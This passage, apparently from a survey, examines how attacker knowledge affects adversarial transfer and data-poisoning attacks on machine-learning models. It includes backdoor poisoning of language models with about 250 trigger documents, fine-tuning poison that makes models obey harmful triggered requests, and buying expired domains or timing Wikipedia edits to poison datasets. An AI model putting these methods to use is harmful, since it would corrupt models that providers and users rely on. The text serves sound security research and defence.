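An attacker who can train one surrogate can train more and make use of the differences between them. Gubri's doctoral dissertation on transfer treats the target's unknown weights as random variables. A translucent-box attacker does not know r, the randomness of the target's training run. The target is one draw from the set of models that the recipe could have produced, and each surrogate is another. An example that fools many surrogates will therefore probably fool the target too.

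The linear example shows why this helps. Suppose one surrogate points along (1, 0) and another along (0, −1). Each gives no weight to one of the inputs, and their cosines with the target are 0.6 and 0.8. An attacker who lowers the sum of the two scores moves along (−1, +1), which has a cosine of 0.99 and needs a change of 0.202. The two bad surrogates together do better than the good one, (4, −3), because their errors partly cancel.

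Ge and colleagues tested this idea on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothes. They compared nine training schemes, eight of them with a defence, and used 16 networks for each scheme on each dataset. All their attacks were targeted and used the method from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which looks for a small change that makes the chosen wrong label score higher than every other label by a set margin. A larger margin provides the overshoot needed for the attack to transfer.

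They compared three strategies:

- The attacker makes examples on one surrogate. Ge and colleagues did this with two of the 16 networks separately and tried the examples on the other 14.
- The attacker makes examples that fool eight surrogates at once, by minimising the sum of their losses. The other eight networks served as targets.
- The attacker again uses eight surrogates, then tries each example on seven more and keeps it only if it fools at least five. The sixteenth network is the target, and the last eight networks took turns in this role.

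Examples made on a single surrogate often failed to transfer, especially when the change was small. For changes of equal size, examples made on eight surrogates transferred significantly more often. Those that also passed the five-of-seven test transferred more often still, again most clearly for small changes. However, fooling eight networks takes a bigger change than fooling one. For undefended networks, the average length of the change rose from 0.17 to 0.25 on CIFAR-10, from 0.12 to 0.22 on Fashion-MNIST, and from 2.12 to 2.50 on MNIST.

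The five-of-seven test suits an attacker who gets only a few attempts, and Ge and colleagues recommend it against services that limit queries. It succeeds partly by discarding weak examples. An attacker who can use any picture loses only computing time, but one who needs a particular picture mislabelled may find that no version of it passes the test.

Each example that passes has fooled most of a group of networks that were not used to make it. For undefended networks on CIFAR-10, 35% of the examples with a change shorter than 0.4 passed, as did 93% of those between 0.4 and 0.8 and all of those between 0.8 and 1.2. An attacker without the weights therefore needed a change perhaps two to five times as long as the white-box average of 0.17 to be nearly certain of success. That change is still tiny compared with the average distance of 18.3 between two CIFAR-10 photographs of the same kind of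 object.

The results for the defended networks show how much an attacker gains by knowing the defence. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 examples that passed, for changes between 0.4 and 0.8, with one column for each choice of surrogates.

| Target's defence | How it works | Surrogates with the same defence | Surrogates with no defence | Surrogates with Random Spiking and adversarial training |
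|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 93% | 93% | 43% |
| Dropout | Switches off random units during training | 93% | 93% | 43% |
| Distillation | Trains a second network on the first one's probabilities | 77% | 85% | 39% |
| Region-based classification | Takes a vote over many noisy copies of the picture | Not tested | 81% | 37% |
| Dropout and adversarial training | Also trains on adversarial examples | 90% | 4% | 49% |
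| MagNet | Rejects unusual pictures and cleans up the rest | 52% | 1% | 38% |
| Random Spiking | Replaces the outputs of random units with noise during training | 51% | 2% | 36% |
| Random Spiking and dropout | Combines the two | 52% | 4% | 36% |
| Random Spiking and adversarial training | Also trains on adversarial examples | 33% | 0.6% | 33% |

An attacker who copied everything except the defence had almost no success against five of the eight defences. When the copy included the defence, the pass rate against those five was between 33% and 90%. In these cases, publication would help the attacker a great deal if the provider described its defence along with the model.

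However, surrogates trained with the strongest defence (last column) had a pass rate of at least 33% against every target, whatever its defence. For changes between 0.8 and 1.2, the rate was between 73% and 87% for all nine schemes. An attacker who does not know which defence the provider uses could therefore pick a strong one and expect reasonable results, if a somewhat larger change is acceptable. This is presumably the advantage of smooth surrogates that Demontis and colleagues found, since both adversarial training and Random Spiking train a network to tolerate disturbances.

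### Secret randomness as a defence

Ge and colleagues reason that if a defence holds up better against a translucent-box attacker than against a white-box one, the difference must come from the randomness of training, because the two attackers otherwise know the same things. A provider can therefore widen the gap by adding more randomness, which was one purpose of Random Spiking. *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* proposes a simpler measure, adding a little random noise to the weights after training.

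Ge's later dissertation, *Using Randomness to Defend Against Adversarial Examples in Computer Vision*, goes further with a defence called MoNet. It reduces the number of colours in each picture, then encrypts the pixels with a secret random key before they reach the network. An attacker who knows the whole procedure but not the key still has to train surrogates under a different key. Ge reports that MoNet resists transferred examples significantly better, with a small loss of accuracy.

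This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, since only the key is secret. In an ordinary network, r is a weak key because models trained with different values of r are so similar that an attack on one often works on another. MoNet replaces r with a stronger key.

### Academic papers and private data

The paper by Ge and colleagues is a good example of the academic setting in which they consider the translucent-box attacker realistic. It specifies the architecture, the batch size, the number of passes through the data and the schedule for the size of the training steps, and anyone can download the datasets. A reader could train another network like the 16 in the paper. But even academic papers don't always give complete instructions. When Ge and colleagues rebuilt MagNet, they found a small discrepancy between the paper and the released code, and checked with MagNet's authors before following the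 code.

If a company publishes an equally detailed method but keeps its training data private, an attacker may still be able to build a useful copy from other data of the same kind. The surrogates in the experiment on eights and nines were trained without any of the target's training pictures. In malware detection, a more practical case, an antivirus company may keep its collection of apps private, but an attacker can gather others and label them with VirusTotal, the scanning service that supplied the labels for DREBIN.

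In both of these experiments, however, the attacker's data came from the same collection as the target's. An outsider can't easily do this with a bank's transactions or a hospital's scans, and a substitute from elsewhere would differ from the originals in systematic ways. Training more surrogates would not solve the problem. Averaging cancels the errors that differ from one surrogate to the next, such as those caused by r, but all the surrogates share the errors that come from the data. If the attacker's data contain no trace of the second input's effect, every surrogate in the linear example will point along (1, 0), and the attack will need a change of 0.333 however many the attacker trains. (An attacker who can query the target can correct some of these errors by training on its answers.)

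Neither Ge's team nor Demontis's measured how quickly transfer declines as the attacker's data become less similar to the target's. Combining success rates from other papers is a poor substitute, because researchers test transfer in different ways. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), Wang, Ge (a different Ge) and colleagues still found no standard framework for evaluating transfer attacks.

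Keeping the features private may protect a provider more than keeping the algorithm private. Demontis and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the features. For images, this gives the attacker no extra information, because everyone knows that the features are pixels. For malware, it means knowing which 5,000 properties the detector examines, out of about a million that the researchers started with. A company that published such a list would reveal something outsiders could not easily guess.

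Cost is the other difference between an academic setting and a commercial one. Ge and colleagues, whose best strategy uses 15 surrogates, write that an attacker with enough knowledge and time can easily train multiple surrogates. This is true for networks that learn from 50,000 small photographs. But if a company spent millions on a single training run, few attackers could afford to repeat it even once, despite having the complete recipe and all the data. They would have to train a much smaller model. Simpler surrogates worked well for Demontis and colleagues, but their targets were models that anyone could have trained on an ordinary computer.

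## How much must someone know to poison training data?

A poisoner acts before the target's weights exist, and so has to predict which weights the provider's training will produce from the clean and planted data together. In the symbols of Biggio and Roli's tuple, the poisoner's nested optimisation problem is to

choose P to maximise G(w), where w = train(f, F(D ∪ P), r)

P is the set of poison points, usually at most a small fraction of D. G measures how well the trained model serves the attacker, such as its error rate on ordinary email or the score it gives one particular message. F is any filter that removes suspicious data before training. Solving this two-level problem exactly requires knowing f, F and D, and an attacker who doesn't know one of them has to guess it.

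### Moving an average

The simplest model is an average. Suppose a provider has 100 clean measurements with a mean of 0, and an attacker can add five more. To raise the mean to 0.5, the attacker needs all 105 measurements to add up to 105 × 0.5 = 52.5. The clean ones add up to 0, so the attacker sets each of the five to 10.5.

To make this calculation, the attacker must know D, or at least its size and mean. If the provider really had 1,000 clean measurements, the same five points would raise the mean to only 52.5/1,005, or about 0.05. The attacker would have had to set each point to 100.5 to reach the intended mean.

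The result also depends on F, the provider's filter. If the provider discards every value above 6, the filter removes all five points and the mean stays at 0. An attacker who knows the limit can set all five to 6, which moves the mean to 30/105, or about 0.29. That is the most five points can achieve under this filter, and reaching 0.5 would take ten.

Finally, the calculation depends on f. Suppose the provider uses the median, the middle value in sorted order. Five high points then move the result to the 53rd lowest of the 100 clean values, whether the attacker sets those points to 10.5 or 10,000.

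### Getting past data filters

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) studied the same problem with real classifiers. Their attacker tries to raise the error rate of a linear classifier by adding poison equal to 3% of the clean training data. Before training, the defender discards the 5% of each class that looks most anomalous. Koh and colleagues tried five filters. One measures each point's distance from its class average, another its distance from its nearest neighbours, and a third how badly a preliminary model fits it.

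Koh and colleagues got past the filters in two ways. The nearest-neighbour filter flags a lone point far from the others, but it keeps several poison points in the same place because they are one another's neighbours. They proved that, for two common kinds of linear model, an attacker can do just as much harm by putting all the poison in only two places, one for each class. This doesn't work on a filter that measures distance from the class average, because 3% of the data can hardly move the average. For that kind of filter, they treated the cut-off as a constraint and searched for the most harmful points inside it, like the attacker who sets five measurements to 6.

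The search is slow if the attacker has to recalculate the effect on training every time a poison point moves. One of their attacks avoids this by first picking a set of bad weights that still fit the clean data fairly well, then looking for poison that would make training produce them. On a spam dataset, this attack took 27 seconds to reach a 17% error rate, while the direct method took 286 minutes.

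The best attack raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam dataset, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, a set of film reviews that the model sorts into positive and negative. These results held for all five filters, so the attacker did not need to know which one the defender used. Earlier attacks that ignored filtering failed. The attacks did less damage on two image datasets, and Koh and colleagues can only speculate about why.

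Koh and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the clean training data, the training procedure and even the test data used to measure the error. They admit that a real attacker might not have all this, but they follow a principle called security by design, under which a defender should aim to withstand even attackers who have the information. They do not claim that publication would reveal it. They add that some attackers would naturally know the test data. For example, someone who wants a classifier to accept fake news from a certain website has already chosen the test cases.

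They then took some of the knowledge away, using the Enron data:

- Without the test data, the attacker optimised against the clean training data instead. The error rate under the strongest attack fell from 23.7% to 19.0%, and under the weakest from 18.3% to 10.9%.
- When the defender used a tenth of the regularisation that the attacker expected, the strongest attack still produced an error rate of 22% against the filter based on class averages. The weakest fell below 10%.
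- When the attacker was wrong about the optimisation algorithm or the loss function, the attacks still worked against four of the filters. The filter that uses a preliminary model's fit prevented much of the damage, because the attacker could no longer predict which points it would reject.

Koh and colleagues did not test an attacker who lacks the clean data. They expect a similar dataset to work almost as well if it is large enough, because their attacks depend on the clean data mainly through an average. The attacker in the measurement example also needed only the size and mean of D.

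All of these experiments used linear models, where the random seed (r) hardly matters. Koh and colleagues warn that poison designed for a neural network trained with one seed might fail if the network is trained with another.

### Hiding features, algorithms and data

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, tested how an attack performs when the attacker loses one kind of knowledge at a time. FAIL stands for the four things they varied: the features the attacker knows, the learning algorithm, the training instances the attacker has, and leverage, meaning which features the attacker can change. The first three match X, f and D. Leverage is separate, since an attacker may know that a malware detector checks a program's reputation score but be unable to change it.

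StingRay, an attack by Suciu and colleagues, makes a model misclassify one chosen target while leaving its overall accuracy almost unchanged. For example, to get a malicious Android app past a detector trained on DREBIN, StingRay takes harmless apps that resemble the malicious one and adds about ten of its features, such as permissions, to each. The detector then learns to associate those features with harmless apps. The attacker does not control the labels, so the altered apps must look harmless to whoever labels them. Suciu and colleagues submitted such apps to VirusTotal. Among those whose originals VirusTotal still considered harmless, 89% were also labeled harmless.

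They ran 1,717 attacks on the malware detector, in which poison made up at most 0.5% of the training set. They also ran 100 attacks in each condition on a neural network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, using up to 64 poison pictures to update a network they had already trained. In each case the attacker tested the poison on a surrogate and released it only if it worked there. The table gives the share of attacks that then succeeded on the real target.

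| What the attacker lacked | Malware detector | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 70% |
| Some of the features | 3–12% | 63–71% |
| The exact algorithm or architecture | 33–35% | 65–67% |
| Part of the training data | 27% | 68% |
| Some or all of the training data, with similar data added | 21–29% | 62–69% |
| The ability to change some features | 32% | 70–78% |

For the malware detector, knowing the features mattered most. An attacker who knew 60% of them succeeded 12% of the time, and one who knew 20% succeeded 3% of the time. The second attacker would also have overestimated their success, since 79% of the attacks worked on the surrogate. Hiding the algorithm reduced success by only about a third. A security company would therefore help a poisoner less by publishing its algorithm than by publishing its feature list. Suciu and colleagues note that such companies already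 rely on undisclosed features.

For the image classifier, by contrast, none of the restrictions made much difference. When features were hidden, the attacker could not see the edges of each photograph, which probably contain little that the network needs. With only 100 attacks per condition, gaps of a few percentage points could be due to chance. Even an attacker with full knowledge could not predict the outcome exactly, because the software processed the training data in a slightly different order each time. Such attacks succeeded 78% of the time on the attacker's copy and 70% on the target.

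Suciu and colleagues ran similar tests on an evasion attack on handwritten digits, and its success rate fell much more than the poisoning attack's. It dropped from 80% to between 10% and 20% when the attacker's network had fewer layers or fewer units than the target. So a poisoner may need less precise knowledge of the architecture than an evader, at least for these two attacks.

### Poisoning a model that Google trained

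Poisoning is harder when a network is trained from scratch, because the attacker lacks the known starting point that an existing network provides. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack for this case. The attacker wants the finished network to label one particular photograph of a bird as a dog, and may only make slight changes to correctly labeled photographs of dogs.

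Solving the two-level problem exactly would mean tracing the effect of every altered pixel through a complete training run. Huang and colleagues simulated only two training steps and adjusted the pictures so that these steps moved the model towards giving the wrong answer. Poison made with one surrogate suited only that surrogate, so they used 24 surrogates at different stages of training and restarted each from new random weights when its training ended. Ge's team used several surrogates in their transfer attacks for the same reason.

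The attack succeeded between 40% and 90% of the time when poison made up 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 pictures, depending on the architecture and the two classes involved. Every network was trained from scratch with a new random seed. The success rate was 95% when the attacker had correctly guessed the learning rate, batch size and other training settings, and between 76% and 98% when those settings were changed.

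A wrong guess about the architecture could cost more. The table shows the success rate for each combination of three architectures.

| Attacker's surrogate | Target: ConvNetBN | Target: ResNet20 | Target: VGG13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNetBN | 90% | 48% | 87% |
| ResNet20 | 72% | 72% | 85% |
| VGG13 | 56% | 26% | 49% |

An attacker who does not know the victim model's architecture can still do well by choosing a good surrogate model. Poison made with ResNet20 worked at least 72% of the time on all three architectures, and it worked much better on VGG13 than poison made with VGG13 itself.

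Huang and colleagues then tried Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model on pictures the customer uploads but does not reveal the architecture or training method. They uploaded CIFAR-10 together with the poison they had made on ResNet20, and trained 20 models. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 15% of the time, and the models' general accuracy hardly changed.

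This is good evidence that a secret algorithm does not prevent poisoning, although 15% is far below the laboratory results. It is weaker evidence about attackers who rely on published methods. Huang and colleagues did not know f, but they knew D perfectly because they had supplied it. An outsider who has read a company's paper usually knows f but not D.

### Published lists of training data

Attackers who want to raise a model's error rate on all inputs have to outweigh the clean data, so they benefit from knowing what it contains. Other goals require less knowledge. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned examples train the model to misbehave only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a sticker in a photograph or an odd phrase in a text. Koh and colleagues observe that some backdoor attackers know neither the model nor the training set. For these attackers, the main difficulty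 is getting their examples into the training set.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines poisoning in datasets with hundreds of millions of pictures. Organisations that compile such datasets often cannot distribute the pictures themselves because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. Instead, they publish a fixed list of web addresses with a caption for each, and anyone training on the dataset downloads the pictures from those addresses. The pictures at those addresses can change after the list is published.

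When the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and control what later users of the dataset download from it. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled the dataset and the people who train on it see different pictures. They assume an attacker with few resources, little skill and no inside knowledge, only the published list. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned pictures. The same sum would have bought control of 0.01% of COYO-700M instead. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets they examined. In the talk *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, Carlini says that he did buy such domains and gained control of 0.01% of each of several datasets.

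Earlier research showed that poisoning 0.01% of a dataset of this type can be enough to plant a backdoor or get a chosen picture misclassified. Carlini and colleagues point out that the attacker in that research could also rewrite the captions, whereas the owner of an expired domain can only replace the pictures. However, the attacker can read the captions in the published list and buy the domains whose pictures have useful captions.

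Their other attack targets datasets that contain snapshots of Wikipedia, where moderators undo most vandalism within minutes. The program that takes the snapshots follows a published timetable and goes through the articles in a documented order, so an outsider can predict to the minute when it will reach a given article. An edit made just before that time stays in the snapshot even if a moderator soon reverts it.

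Neither attack involves a surrogate, a gradient or any knowledge of the learning algorithm. The argument from publication still applies, but to the list or timetable that the attacker exploits rather than to methods. Keeping the list secret would be an awkward remedy, because nobody can use such a dataset without it. Carlini and colleagues instead recommend that the compilers also publish a cryptographic hash for each picture, a short code computed from the file that no longer matches if the file changes. Six of the ten datasets now support this check, although it also rejects pictures that a website has merely resized. For Wikipedia, they suggest taking the snapshots in random order or holding back recent edits until moderators have had time to review them.

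### A near-constant number of documents

Even a share as small as 0.01% amounts to more poisoned data as the dataset grows. In the measurement example, ten times as much clean data made the same poison about a tenth as effective. If this were true of large language models, the networks behind chatbots, poisoning them would become harder as companies trained them on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that simple backdoors take roughly the same number of poisoned documents even as models and their training sets grow. The researchers, from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The larger models were trained on more than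 20 times as much clean text as the smaller ones. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. The attack counted as a success if the trained model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the poison being a smaller share of their training text. The attacker probably also benefits because the trigger does not occur in the clean text, so more clean text does not contradict the poison. In an attack that aims to shift an average, by contrast, each clean point reduces the poison's effect.

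The attacker needed to know almost nothing about the training except that it would include these documents, because the poison did not depend on the model f, the rest of the training set D or any surrogate model. Writing the documents did not require solving a two-level optimization problem.

After initial training, companies usually fine-tune a language model on a smaller set of examples to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues poisoned this stage with examples that taught the model to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5-turbo, which they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service, without seeing its weights. But in these tests they wrote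 the fine-tuning data themselves. An outsider would first have to get examples into a company's private collection, and Souly and colleagues say researchers have studied this much less than poisoning the public web.

Later work suggests some caution about the figure of 250. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds, in experiments with models that learned from gibberish or from sudden switches into French, that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and how far its training has progressed. These experiments varied the share of poisoned text, not the number of documents, so they do not directly contradict the earlier result, but they make it less likely that a single number applies to all models.

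The documents also have to reach the training set. Companies collect web pages with a crawler, discard duplicates and low-quality text, and train on what remains. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) traces planted text from the web page, through crawling and cleaning, to its effect on the finished model's behaviour. It argues that earlier research concentrated on unusually small targets, since Wikipedia provides only 0.067% of the documents in one modern collection, while most of the rest come from general web crawls. According to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), follow-up studies have found that poisoned text can get into realistic crawls, and that the trigger does not have to appear explicitly in the planted text.

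It is less clear whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues did not test this with realistic fine-tuning. In a related experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the effect slowly weakened as the model continued to train on clean text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* credits them with showing that such behaviour survives fine-tuning, but they attribute that finding to Zhang and colleagues, who poisoned 0.1% of the data for models with up to 7 billion weights. *Agentic Backdoors* addresses a harder question, whether poison on the web can make an AI agent take a chosen action after all of its later training. An outsider cannot test a backdoor against that later training without knowing what it involves, so knowledge of the process may be more useful for making a backdoor last than for planting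 one.

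## How much does each piece of knowledge improve an attack?

Suciu and colleagues measured how much each piece of knowledge helps a poisoning attacker by removing the pieces one at a time. Few experiments on evasion separate the pieces as cleanly. The largest recent one, by Fenaux and colleagues, varies only one fact about the target, whether it has a defence against adversarial examples. The attacker has no weights and sends no queries, so the main decision is which surrogate to attack.

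### Matching the surrogate to the target

Fenaux and colleagues used 181 public image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The defended ones came from RobustBench, a public collection of models with published defences. Eighteen models served as surrogates, and the other 163 were attacked with nine transfer methods. The attacker aimed to cause any wrong label, and could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

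For each dataset they picked the defended surrogates that were weakest, median and strongest against an attacker with the weights. The table gives the targets' error rates, averaged over the nine attacks. These rates include pictures the targets get wrong without any attack.

| Target | No attack | Undefended surrogates | Defended surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 20.7–28.2% |
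| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 19.4–21.3% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 29.6–32.4% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 31.8–32.7% |

Attacks work better when the surrogate and target are both defended or both undefended, but the benefit is much larger for undefended targets. Against undefended CIFAR-10 models, attacks built on undefended surrogates add 71 points of error, while those built on defended surrogates add at most 22. Against defended models, the average attack does little harm with either kind of surrogate.

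The averages include some weak attacks that a real attacker would avoid. One of the stronger attacks is VNI-FGSM, a version of the repeated gradient-sign method built for transfer. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, it added 3.4 points of error with undefended surrogates and 17.2 points with the median defended surrogate, about five times as much. On ImageNet, the same change in surrogate raised the added error from 1.7 points to 8.1.

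Researchers had usually tested transfer attacks with undefended surrogates only, which made defended models look safer than they were. If the attacker can pick the best of the nine attacks, testing this way understates the added error by a factor of 3.7 on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues therefore ask anyone who develops a new transfer attack, or a defence against one, to test it with defended surrogates too.

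The attacker did not need to know which defence the target used, since the models in RobustBench have many different ones. Similarly, Ge's team found that surrogates with one strong defence worked reasonably well against every target. The strength of the surrogate's defence did not seem to matter much either. Fenaux and colleagues tried ten CIFAR-10 surrogates of increasing robustness, and for each attack the correlation between robustness and success lay between −0.5 and 0.5. With only ten surrogates, though, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

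The LGV attack partly avoids the need to match the surrogate to the target. It continues training the surrogate in large steps before attacking it, which Fenaux and colleagues suspect destroys the surrogate's defence. Even with the strongest defended surrogate, LGV produced a 95.5% error rate on undefended CIFAR-10 models.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the surrogates' defences, because the surrogates also differ in architecture and training. It also uses only three defended surrogates per dataset and reports no confidence intervals. The 50-point gap on undefended CIFAR-10 models is too large for these limitations to matter, but they make the gaps of two or three points on defended ImageNet models less certain.

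### The price of disclosing a defence

If attackers do better when they match the target, a company that announces its defence would seem to be helping them. Fenaux and colleagues measure how much it helps by treating the choice of models as a game. The company runs either a defended or an undefended model, and the attacker uses either a defended or an undefended surrogate. The attacker wants a high error rate and the company wants a low one. These are the error rates for VNI-FGSM on ImageNet:

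| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

Suppose the company discloses whether its model is defended. The attacker then uses a surrogate of the same kind, and the error rate is 58.16% if the model is undefended and 36.41% if it is defended. The company therefore defends its model.

Now suppose it keeps the choice secret. It can do slightly better by occasionally running an undefended model, because an attacker with a defended surrogate then gets only 34.84%. It can't do this often, or the attacker will switch to an undefended surrogate and get 58.16%. If q is the probability that the model is undefended, the company's best q is the one that makes the attacker's two options equally good:

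58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

This gives q = 0.2153, and both sides equal 36.07%. Disclosure therefore lowers the company's score from 36.41% to 36.07%, a drop of 0.34 percentage points, or about 17 of the 5,000 test pictures.

This is a small cost for information that seemed so valuable. The reason is that the attacker can usually guess the answer. A company that expects attacks will defend its model most of the time, so the attacker's best strategy is to use a defended surrogate 94.7% of the time without being told anything. An attacker who always did so would get at least 34.84%, which means that disclosure could never be worth more than 1.57 points here. Against the company's best strategy, that attacker gets 36.41% when the model is defended and 1.57 points less when it is not, so

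cost of disclosure = q × (36.41 − 34.84) = 0.2153 × 1.57 ≈ 0.34

On CIFAR-10, disclosing a defence against VNI-FGSM does not help the attacker. A defended surrogate produces an error rate of 29.82% on undefended models and 29.47% on defended ones, so the company gains nothing by leaving its model undefended. The attacker can therefore work out, without being told, that the company always defends.

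Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for all nine attacks on both datasets. The company lost between 0.02 and 1.04 points from disclosure in 11 of the 18 cases, and the average loss over all 18 was 0.24. They then let the attacker choose the attack as well as the surrogate, which is more realistic. In that setting, the company lost nothing from disclosure on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet, or about nine pictures in 5,000.

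They conclude that transparency "can non-trivially damage model robustness". Disclosure can't come out ahead under the rules of the game, because a company that discloses must commit to one kind of model, while a company that keeps quiet may do the same or choose at random. The experiment measures the size of the damage, and "non-trivially" seems too strong for it. The choice of surrogate does not change the damage much. In the ImageNet game, the damage is 0.53 points when the weakest defended surrogate replaces the median one, and 0.41 points when the strongest does.

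The game also counts only attacked pictures. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the defended models are wrong 28.3% of the time and the undefended ones 24.2%. This 4.1-point difference is about twelve times the loss from disclosure against VNI-FGSM, and it affects every honest customer. It would matter much more to a company than the wording of an announcement.

The company also does not have to hide its strategy to benefit from secrecy. When q is 0.2153, the error rate is 36.07% whichever surrogate the attacker uses, so knowing q does not help the attacker. Kerckhoffs's principle applies here too, because the company could publish its exact probabilities and keep secret only the outcome of the random choice, which acts as the key.

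The result covers only a small disclosure, that a model has some defence. Ge and colleagues' results for surrogates with the target's own defence suggest that publishing the defence itself could help attackers more. Fenaux and colleagues expect that a company could gain more from secrecy if it chose at random among several dissimilar defences, but they did not test this.

### Weights, data and training methods

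An earlier survey by Fenaux and Kerschbaum tries to rank many kinds of attacker knowledge. Within each of its four categories (model, data, training and defence), one piece of knowledge ranks above another if an attacker who has the first can work out the second. Weights rank above scores, because an attacker with the weights can run the model. Scores rank above labels, because the label is whichever class has the highest score. Some pairs, such as a model's scores and its exact architecture, cannot be ranked because neither reveals the other.

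This gives a partial order within each category but no single ranking of everything an attacker might know. To see which knowledge matters in practice, Fenaux and Kerschbaum compiled success rates reported since 2022. The table shows their results for undefended models, counting any wrong label as a success.

| What the attacker has | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nearly 100% | 96–100% |
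| Scores from queries | 100% | 98.5% |
| Labels from queries | Not reported | 99.5% |
| Training data and some or all of the training method | 93% | 19–93% |
| Exact architecture, similar data and part of the training method | 87% | Not reported |
| Unrelated data and the training method | 47% | Not reported |

Almost any kind of access is enough to attack an undefended model. Attacks that use only queries do as well as attacks that use the weights, and the best transfer attacks come close. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that transfer may be easier than researchers had thought if the attacker has the training data and training method.

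They also conclude that the data are critical, because success on CIFAR-10 falls from about 90% to 47% when the attacker has only unrelated data. This drop is limited evidence, because it may be due as much to the attack method as to the data. The 47% comes from one attack, BIA, on a custom model, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum call the result unreliable. BIA was also weak in the later experiments on 181 models, where it produced an error rate of 46% on undefended CIFAR-10 targets while seven of the other eight attacks reached at least 82%.

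The four transfer attacks on ImageNet had nearly the same information, but their success rates ranged from 19% to 93%, so the method can matter a lot. The attacks also worked under different limits. One could change 1,024 pixels by any amount, while others could change every pixel slightly.

For defended models, the compiled figures can be misleading. A transfer attack on CIFAR-10 had an average success rate of 47.5%, higher than any of the attacks that used the weights, because it was tested against weaker defences. On the one target trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, its success rate was only 21.6%.

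A fairer estimate of what weights are worth comes from setting some of these results beside the later experiments:

- On a dozen defended CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, an attack with the weights raised the average error rate from 12.5% to 42.1%, or by about 30 points. VNI-FGSM with a defended surrogate added 17 points to a similar starting rate, a little over half as much.
- On five defended ImageNet models, an attack with the weights added 29 points. VNI-FGSM added 8, or just over a quarter as much.
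- On undefended CIFAR-10 models, LGV reached an error rate of 98.4% without the weights, which leaves almost nothing for the weights to add.

The fractions are rough because the studies used different models, but they suggest that knowing the weights helps an attacker most against a well-defended model and very little against an undefended one.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum report that most of the transfer attacks they studied train surrogates with the target's own training method, although the papers do not list this among the attacker's assumptions. So the black-box attackers with process knowledge in the paper on projected gradient descent were not unusual. An attacker who already has the weights gains almost nothing from knowing the data or the training method.

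### Giving the same attack more information

Comparing different attacks can't separate the effect of the attacker's knowledge from the effect of a better method. In their review of black-box attacks, Suya and colleagues found that researchers often test a new attack that uses surrogate models against an old one that doesn't, and credit the improvement to their own method.

Suya and colleagues checked one such claim. The older method, Square Attack, searches at random, using only the scores the target returns. The newer one, ODS-RGF, also uses four surrogate models. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way. The attacker first makes adversarial examples on the surrogates and tries them on the target, then runs Square Attack on the pictures for which those examples failed.

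| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack with surrogates | Yes | 100% | 117 |

With surrogates, the old attack, Square Attack, needed about a twentieth of the queries and easily beat the new one. This is one of the cleanest measurements of a surrogate's value, because the query attack is the same with and without surrogates. Square Attack already succeeded every time without them, so the improvement was in the number of queries, which would matter a great deal against a service that limits or inspects them.

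Extra information can also look worthless because nobody has worked out how to use it well. Suya and colleagues compared targeted attacks on a model that returns its top label and a confidence score for it. They tested two attacks that use the score, the method of Ilyas and colleagues for this setting and their own adaptation of Square Attack. SignFlip, which uses only the label, mostly beat both. Having the score can't make an attacker worse off, because the attacker can ignore it. A comparison of published attacks may therefore underestimate what a piece of knowledge is worth.

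Attacks succeed much more often when the target returns a score for every class instead of only a label. With a limit of 10,000 queries, Suya and colleagues report a success rate of 20% for the best label-only attack and nearly 100% for the best attack with full scores. Newer label-only methods have probably narrowed this gap.

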